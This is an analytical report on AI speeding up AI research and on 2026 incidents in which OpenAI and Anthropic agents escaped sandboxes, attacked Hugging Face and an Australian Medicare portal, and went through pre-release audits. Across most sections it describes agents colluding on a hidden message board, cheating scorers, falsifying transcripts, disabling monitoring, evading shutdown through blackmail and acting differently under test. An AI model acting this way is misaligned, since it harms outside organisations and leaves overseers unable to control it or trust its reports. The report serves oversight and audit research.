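If AI takes over half of the research work and does it almost instantly, the whole goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Going from 90% to 99% would add far more speed than all the automation before it, even though the step would look small on a chart of how much research AI does. Because most of the acceleration would come late, a modest effect on the pace today is weak evidence that the effect will stay modest.

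### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up research once without starting a loop that keeps accelerating. Such a loop requires each generation of models to speed up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next improvement.

If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as before and every generation takes the same amount of work, the interval between models falls from six months to four, and then to about two months and three weeks. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each generation may take more work than the last. If the work doubles each time, the interval grows from six months to eight, even though AI is helping more than ever. If the work grows by exactly 1.5 times, models keep arriving every six months, and the company would need AI to do a huge amount of research just to keep up its old pace.

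Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which people stay in control while AI keeps speeding up the work. In its illustration, reported by The Decoder, a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Progress would not necessarily increase by the same factor, because experiments would still need chips. According to gentic.news, computing power determines the pace of progress even in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement.

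Growth in computing power also makes it harder to tell how much AI contributes. Companies keep buying more chips, which let them run more experiments and train larger models whether or not AI is doing the research. If new models begin to arrive faster, the added chips may be part of the reason. AI may also be helping even if the pace stays the same, by making up for problems that have become harder. Outsiders who see only the release dates and test scores of models can't separate these causes.

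### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets a threshold for this danger. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, describes the concern as AI that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where this could threaten international security. Those fields include energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI itself.

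The threshold for AI research is reached when AI doubles the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026 after readers found it unclear. A company can cross the threshold while people still take part in every project, because the threshold is based on the overall rate of progress.

On November 2, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the definition of dramatically accelerated progress. On November 10, it filed another amendment saying it had determined that the threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than what it had observed from current models.

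A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. In it, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Still, they make it unclear whether AI has already doubled Anthropic's pace. The best reading is that Anthropic thinks, without being sure, that its released models have not done this, and expects later ones to.

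The determination does not mean that Claude can build its own successor. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports no evidence that Anthropic has developed such a system. Anthropic told investors that if Claude ever becomes technically able to design and build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight, the company does not expect to be able to use it that way safely.

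Claims in a prospectus call for caution. A company selling shares wants to warn investors about every serious risk, because they may sue if it leaves one out, but it also wants to impress them, and faster research is a selling point. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, argues that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the filing downplays the danger. So an announcement that AI will soon double the pace could be both a warning and an advertisement. The announcement also had a drawback for Anthropic, though, because meeting the threshold calls for additional safeguards, and it came nine days before the company's shares were due to start trading.

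### What could trigger an upstream control

A control that applies only when AI is contributing a lot to AI research needs a way to tell when that has happened, but outsiders mostly lack the data. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by companies, from frontier AI developers to leading hardware vendors, on the share of research that is automated, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. They conclude that it is unclear how much AI is speeding up AI research.

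Measured acceleration is closest to what people are worried about, and a rule based on it would not penalise a company for using AI to write a lot of unimportant code. Its main weakness is that it comes late. Anthropic admitted in its October filing that much of its evidence on the pace comes from "lagging indicators", and that it has limited ability to measure acceleration from its most recent or unreleased models, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*. Anthropic has also warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it happens.

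A doubling in the pace of AI progress could go undetected for months. Suppose an index of AI ability normally rises by one point a month, and any single reading can be off by three points. If the pace doubles, the index gains one extra point a month, so the extra gain takes more than three months to exceed the possible error. By then the company has made more than six months of progress at the old rate. It would still have to show that AI, rather than a new supply of chips, caused the speed-up.

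Anthropic avoided this delay by relying on a forecast. That is sensible, because a threshold that a company can recognise only in hindsight gives little protection. But outsiders can't easily check a company's forecast for models it hasn't built. A company that wanted to avoid extra safeguards could lower its forecast, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong in time.

The share of research that AI leads would give earlier warning than the pace of research. Anthropic's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, while the company was still unsure whether its pace had doubled. But a legal trigger based on this share would depend heavily on definitions. If a rule applied at 50%, a company could stay below it by splitting projects into smaller tasks and keeping the important ones under a person's name, or by having researchers do slightly more of each task. Independent reviewers could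 limit this by rating a random sample of the work themselves, if the company let them see it.

Computing power is easier to count. A company has to decide which jobs run on its chips, so it could record how much computing power goes to experiments that an AI system designed and started. That record would exist before anyone knew the results, so it would be an earlier signal than acceleration. OpenAI reported that the share of its computing power going to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold. This suggests that at least one company can produce roughly this kind of figure, although coding and running experiments are different uses.

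This measure also has problems. Someone has to decide whether an experiment counts as AI-directed if Claude designed it and a researcher approved it after a quick look. Computing power doesn't measure whether anyone learned anything from an experiment, and a better model might need fewer experiments to make the same progress. Still, the measure seems the most promising trigger for an early review, because an auditor could check the reported figure against the company's machine records. Measured acceleration could then help determine how serious the situation is.

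Some controls shouldn't wait for any of these measurements. Sarma and colleagues describe AI that does research inside a company as an existing security problem, because it has insider access to the most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the development of future systems, even if AI had barely changed the company's pace of research.

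## Incidents during training, testing and internal use

An AI agent with insider access can also do damage when no attacker has compromised it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, mostly while the companies were testing the agents. In the table, the time to disclosure runs from the start of each incident to the first public statement, unless the entry gives another end point.

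| Case | Date in 2026 | Stage | Harm to outsiders | Who noticed or reported it | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security tests | From April | Evaluation | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Mid-May or earlier | Internal use, including an evaluation | Unauthorised post on a public website | OpenAI | At least 10 weeks |
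| Message board among OpenAI's agents | From 12 May | Training | None reported | An OpenAI team, in late May | 12 weeks |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | Evaluation | Access to non-public statistics and program files | OpenAI, in a later review | 12 weeks to the agency, over three months to the public |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Evaluation | Break-in, theft of credentials, access to private data | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
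| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Training | None reported | OpenAI, within minutes | About 5 days |

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI withdrew an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods because the model published test results online. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another failure, in which the model tried to obtain other systems' private answers from the computers that ran a test.

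OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured these failures. The new model differed from earlier ones mainly in its persistence. Earlier models gave up when they met a barrier, but this one kept trying for an hour until it found a way out of its sandbox. In a half-hour test, the old and new models might have looked much the same.

During the pause in access, OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on what had gone wrong. It also trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI announced all this on 20 July, several weeks after limited internal use had resumed.

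Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a failed attempt to reach other employees' computing jobs. The result is encouraging, but the replay is a weak test of how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure, because OpenAI had designed them with these failures in mind.

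An audit before release could not have prevented any of this, because the model was still internal. An audit before internal use might have, but only if the auditors ran longer tests than OpenAI did. The failures exposed a gap in one set of tests, but testing is still useful. By OpenAI's account, improving the model on the new evaluations also made it safer in real use. In December the company said that fixed tests cover only known risks, so developers need to combine them with monitoring and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026).

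OpenAI concluded from the episode that a company should start with limited access, watch closely and pause if something goes wrong. This approach works well when the first failures are mild. A stray post on a public website did little damage, but agents from another OpenAI project soon went much further.

### From a training run to Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July attack back to May, when the company was starting to train several new research models with reinforcement learning. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work separately, but on 12 May one of them left a message for the others on a shared software service, which agents then used as a message board. By 26 May an agent had also reached the internet without permission.

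An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or realise why it mattered. Their staff closed the routes they knew about, and hacking tests resumed. On 8 July the agents set up a new message board, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs.

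Two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the attack at OpenAI's request. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Once it was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in, although a few refused and wrote that it was unethical.

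The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these, which made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers by cheating. But they predicted in their written reasoning that the automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so they looked for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores.

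In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had gone to Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. This matters for prevention because better protection for the solutions would not stop agents that already have them.

Training had also reinforced agents' probing of forbidden parts of their surroundings, which became increasingly frequent during a run that contributed to the main model. Unauthorised messages between agents increased too. OpenAI therefore had its first good opportunity to intervene during training, about six weeks before the attack, when its staff saw the message board in use.

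The main model would never have had a pre-deployment audit, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, in a version with reduced safeguards. An auditor could have examined the customer version and correctly found it much safer. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. If the rate were one run in ten without these protections and one in a thousand with them, an auditor who ran the protected version a hundred times would probably see no attacks.

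### Safety tests need containment too

The agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety test. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to find out how dangerous its models could be, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests. This is a reasonable way to measure the upper limit of an ability, but it involves running a model in its most dangerous form on tasks that reward hacking. An outside auditor who ran the same test would face the same risk, so moving audits earlier would not be enough without a secure place to run them.

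OpenAI also did not monitor the models' written reasoning in these tests, although it already did so for many models in training and most coding agents in internal use. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitor it had in July might have done worse, since OpenAI worked on its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

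Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, after its agents had turned to OpenAI's research systems. Investigators connected the two incidents the next day. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests.

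Anthropic's cases also happened during tests. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Claude models broke into three companies. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations and that the cases went back to April. One of the three models responsible was internal. A malicious software package from another of them ran on 15 systems.

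An incident caused by a misconfigured test is weaker evidence about a model's intentions. If testers tell a model to attack a practice network but accidentally connect the model to a real one, it can harm outsiders while following its instructions. A pre-deployment audit that examined only the model could easily miss such a mistake. To catch it, somebody would have to inspect the test environment before the test began.

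### The Medicare portal

An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The task was not a hacking test. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, the agent retrieved some by breaking into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information.

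Containment is harder because a company can't limit it to tests that look dangerous. In this case, an ordinary research question gave the agent a reason to look for data, and some of the data happened to be private.

Nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company waited another four weeks to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and then wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email about a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

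In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had learned that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026). *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reported that OpenAI also agreed at the hearing that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered.

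A pre-deployment audit would have come too late for this breach, since the model was unreleased and still under evaluation. OpenAI found the problem by searching old records rather than by retesting the model. An outside auditor could do the same kind of search, even during training, but would need access to the company's logs.

### The training run of 20 September

In September, after OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes, an agent in a training run got past the restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had published an account of the incident by 25 September, and the Press Trust of India covered it in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

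California sued OpenAI in November. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but that the run didn't stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested this claim. OpenAI had said in August that after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the complaint is right, either this alert didn't count as one of the most severe or staff were slow to follow the rule.

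OpenAI noticed the problem much sooner than it had in July, and its main weakness was now its slow response. The model was still in training, so an audit of a finished version could not have helped.

Monitoring can also fail in ordinary internal use. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint refers to an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

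### A deliberate test by the UK AI Security Institute

Companies found these incidents while doing other work. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately tested for unauthorised actions and recorded 19 of them, across 10 of its 122 runs.

That is about 8% of the runs, and the affected runs averaged nearly two such actions each. With only 122 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The percentage also depends on the tasks and conditions the institute chose, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave inside a company. But unlike the incident reports, the institute's figures include a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

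A test of this size can find common failures before release. If a model misbehaves in 8% of runs, an auditor has a better than 90% chance of seeing it at least once in 30 runs. Rare failures are much harder to find. A failure that happens once in 100 million runs would almost certainly not show up in 122 runs, but it would happen about ten times in a billion, and OpenAI's review covered billions.

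### Limits of the case reports

Most of what the public knows about these cases is what the companies chose to disclose. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had made 27 incidents public but had described more than 80 to investigators. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the larger figure is the number of times OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not the number of confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI has also notified over 100 organisations, according to Information Age. The cases in the table are therefore a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

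Outsiders have found at least one case that OpenAI had not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A day after the researchers published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. Later that month it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. The framework gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but it is voluntary and OpenAI still decides what it covers.

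The total number of runs is also unknown. "Billions" indicates the scale, but it combines training with evaluation and covers many different tasks. Outsiders cannot calculate an incident rate. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI had more incidents than its competitors or just searched harder, since a company that never reviewed its old runs would have fewer to report.

An independent investigation covered only part of the problem. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and wrote that their report noted anything important that OpenAI had removed from it. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem.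 The evidence that training strengthened the behaviour therefore comes only from OpenAI.

METR has since called for broader investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these should establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. METR also wants investigators to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes, and accepts that the work could take weeks or months. The records may be unreliable, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

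The test conditions further limit the conclusions. Several models had reduced safeguards, some tasks were impossible, and Anthropic's test environments contained mistakes. These cases show what can happen when a company runs a capable model under poor conditions, but not how the same model would behave with its normal safeguards or how often companies create such conditions.

None of the cases shows recursive self-improvement. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's restrictions. Such notes could pass on unwanted behaviour, but they wouldn't make the next model more capable.

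The long-horizon model's unauthorised post came closer. It described a better way to train a small language model, and several later entries in the same public contest used the method, including one by Opus 4.7, a model from a different company, Anthropic. But the contest was about training a very small model, and neither system is known to have used the method to build its own successor.

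## What an audit before release can and cannot show

An audit before release would have come too late for nearly all of those incidents. It can still keep a dangerous product from reaching the public, and outside testers have more experience with these audits than with checks at any earlier stage.

### From scope to decision

An audit begins with an agreement about what the auditors will examine. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. If the company chooses these claims, it also decides what the auditors leave out. For example, auditors who test only a model's hacking ability will learn nothing about whether it can help someone make biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their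 own criteria instead of checking only what the company selects.

The company then gives the auditors access. When METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version with guardrails removed. It also received the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and OpenAI's replies to a questionnaire about risk. Auditors can also ask for evidence about the company. For a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

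Next, the auditors try to draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. A model may fail a task because it lacks a tool or runs out of time, and a customer or a thief could later supply the tool and the time. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated break-in to a company network in two of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, a tester who tried once would have had an 80% chance of seeing it fail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing power changes how difficult a task the agent can solve.

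For these tests the company normally switches off some safeguards, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym. The auditors test the safeguards separately, by attacking them. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its protections against biological misuse, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of the models that act as safety monitors. It also disabled individual protections so that AISI could probe the others on their own. AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on many different dangerous requests. A failed attack by testers with this much help is much better evidence that the safeguards work than a failed attack by someone who has only the public product.

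The auditors then write a report, and the company checks it for trade secrets. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. The review didn't lead METR to change any of its conclusions. But METR pointed out that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public shouldn't rely on the assessment as formal oversight.

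After an audit, the company decides what to do. It can train the model further, add a safeguard, limit who gets access, or accept the risk. Only the company can stop a release, unless a law gives someone else that power. Auditors can warn the company and, if their contract allows it, the public.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half of the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. This was difficult because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

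METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

A simplified example shows how the same runs can produce such different time horizons. Suppose that ten tasks would each take a person 20 hours, and the model completes eight of them, five by cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the model scores three out of ten, and its time horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, it scores eight out of ten, and its time horizon is well above 20 hours. If the tester discards the five doubtful runs, the model scores three out of five, which also puts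 its time horizon above 20 hours but is based on only five tasks.

It isn't obvious which method is right, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have done it honestly, and finding a flaw in the test may itself take a lot of skill. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is reasonable, but weaker than an independent measurement, because some of the evidence came from the company under review.

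METR found the model's misbehaviour reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had caught such behaviour and OpenAI had told METR about it, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved less, METR could become more worried, because the model might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release can't rule out that a model has learned to hide misbehaviour, because ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

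### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested what GPT-6 Astra would choose to do in a simulated hacking exercise where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and websites, so no real system was at risk. AISI counted how often Astra targeted open-source software outside the exercise. In some runs, Astra invented identities, made useful contributions to win the developers' trust, and then submitted malicious code. This is called a supply-chain attack because the code would reach everyone who installed the software.

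OpenAI had the results by the time it released GPT-6 Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, the day the release began, reports that the model behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). AISI published its own account 25 days later. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), that account put Astra's rate of completed attacks at 29.2%, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The two accounts probably cover different sets of runs, so the difference between 12% and 29.2% doesn't mean the model got worse.

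OpenAI defends the release partly by pointing to its safeguards. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which screen for hacking and should block this behaviour in the public version. OpenAI also added a system that monitors for signs of misaligned behaviour when customers use the model with tools.

OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, it gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. In AISI's test of a similar tendency, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Skill may partly explain this, since a model has to be both willing and able to complete a supply-chain attack. Even so, anyone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have judged Astra too favourably, which is a strong argument for having independent auditors design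 their own tests.

Astra's requests for permission make the result harder to interpret. It tried to request permission before taking certain actions in 81% of cases, but it went ahead in 27% after getting only automated replies, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was automated. Such requests make a model easier to supervise only if a person is there to answer them.

### Too little time

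Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days. On two of those days, it had fast access and could see the model's chain of thought. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% (36 of 100) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because it had little time and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

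Some dangerous abilities take longer than three days to investigate properly. On 1 December, AISI published the results of a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, but a typical run took 42.6 hours. Testers can run many copies at once, but they can't study the results of a two-day run, improve the setup and try again within a three-day audit.

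By then, Astra had been out for about three months. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get in. AISI treats the results as a minimum, since better tools or a person guiding the agent could improve them. But the network had no security staff, some of its Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test may therefore understate what the models can do with more help and overstate how easily they could break into a well-defended company.

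### Evaluation awareness

A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is in a test will pass its audit. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported experiments in which a model's reasoning about being tested affected how well it behaved. This evaluation awareness has since become common. In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

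Auditors who read a model's reasoning see only the awareness that the model writes down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic looked inside its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, eight times the rate of written awareness.

The problem is probably growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the previous released Astra model, GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, and thezvi argues that this means OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests have become more misleading. This is plausible, but a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour, so more awareness doesn't prove that the newer model behaves worse outside tests.

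Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's exercise might be a simulation. If it attacked only when it was sure of that, the result would be much weaker evidence about real use. AISI was still reluctant to dismiss the result, because in earlier incidents models from other developers had wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated before they acted outside their permitted scope.

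OpenAI has tried to get around the problem by testing models on real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agents and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final turn, while another model simulated the tools. OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests, and it still did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI left out the cases in which either model showed awareness. The method is promising, but each replay covers only one turn, so it could miss misbehaviour that develops over days. An outside auditor would also need the company's private records to use the method.

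### Artificial conditions and later changes

Tests for deception can also exaggerate the danger. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 AISI report that criticised many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a user's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the model's other options until few were left. The experiment shows that a model can resort to blackmail under pressure, but not how often this would happen in ordinary office use.

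More realistic tests are more informative but can be more dangerous. In another hacking test, AISI gave agents live internet access to make their working conditions closer to a human attacker's. OpenAI reports that nobody told the agents how they could and couldn't use that access, and that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions. AISI has since tightened the security of its evaluations.

Companies also change their products after an audit. On 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated the system card with an appendix about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. An agent that runs continuously has more opportunities to do harm than one that answers a question and waits, even if the weights are identical. OpenAI documented the change, but the tests before release covered a different product.

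Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding expire automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. An audit of Astra might, for example, remain valid only while a person starts each task and OpenAI's monitor is running. If OpenAI then launched an always-on agent, the audit would expire, and customers would know whether the company had obtained a new assessment.

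### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. According to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the standard for staying within its permitted scope and authority, or for telling users what kind of work it had done.

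This is good evidence that tests before release are more than a formality. OpenAI gave up a product that was in some respects better than its existing ones, even though its competitors were releasing new models and no regulator had ordered it to. The flaws were also apparently common enough to show up in a limited number of runs.

However, the decision applied only to the product, and OpenAI reportedly kept the pre-trained base model for further training. That makes sense if the problem was GPT-6.1 Astra's conduct, because different training might fix it. But most of the model's capabilities therefore remained inside the company, available for the next version and exposed to theft.

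OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The system card that thezvi quotes says the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of Jain's two objections to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1. A published pass mark would let outsiders check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

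GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had already been using it internally, which was the use that mattered most, so an outside auditor who first saw the model shortly before its release would have seen it only after that use had begun.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

One remedy is to audit the whole company, on a schedule that doesn't depend on releases. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. Current practice reaches AAL-1 at best. Brundage and colleagues recommend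 AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could be sure the company wasn't deceiving them about anything important. None of the audits in this section comes close to that. If a company gave METR a different checkpoint from the one it was using, METR would have no certain way to tell.

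The levels measure confidence and don't specify when an audit happens, so even a very thorough audit could take place the day before release. The company-wide scope does more to make audits happen earlier, because an auditor who examines internal deployment doesn't have to wait for a product.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR assessed the risk that agents inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. It tied the assessment to a four-week window rather than a launch, so a company couldn't avoid scrutiny of a model by not releasing it.

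Reviewers can also check a company's argument without running any tests. In May, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and lack of detail. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A test of the model would not have exposed these problems. Later in the year, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report, and one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

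### Looking inside the model

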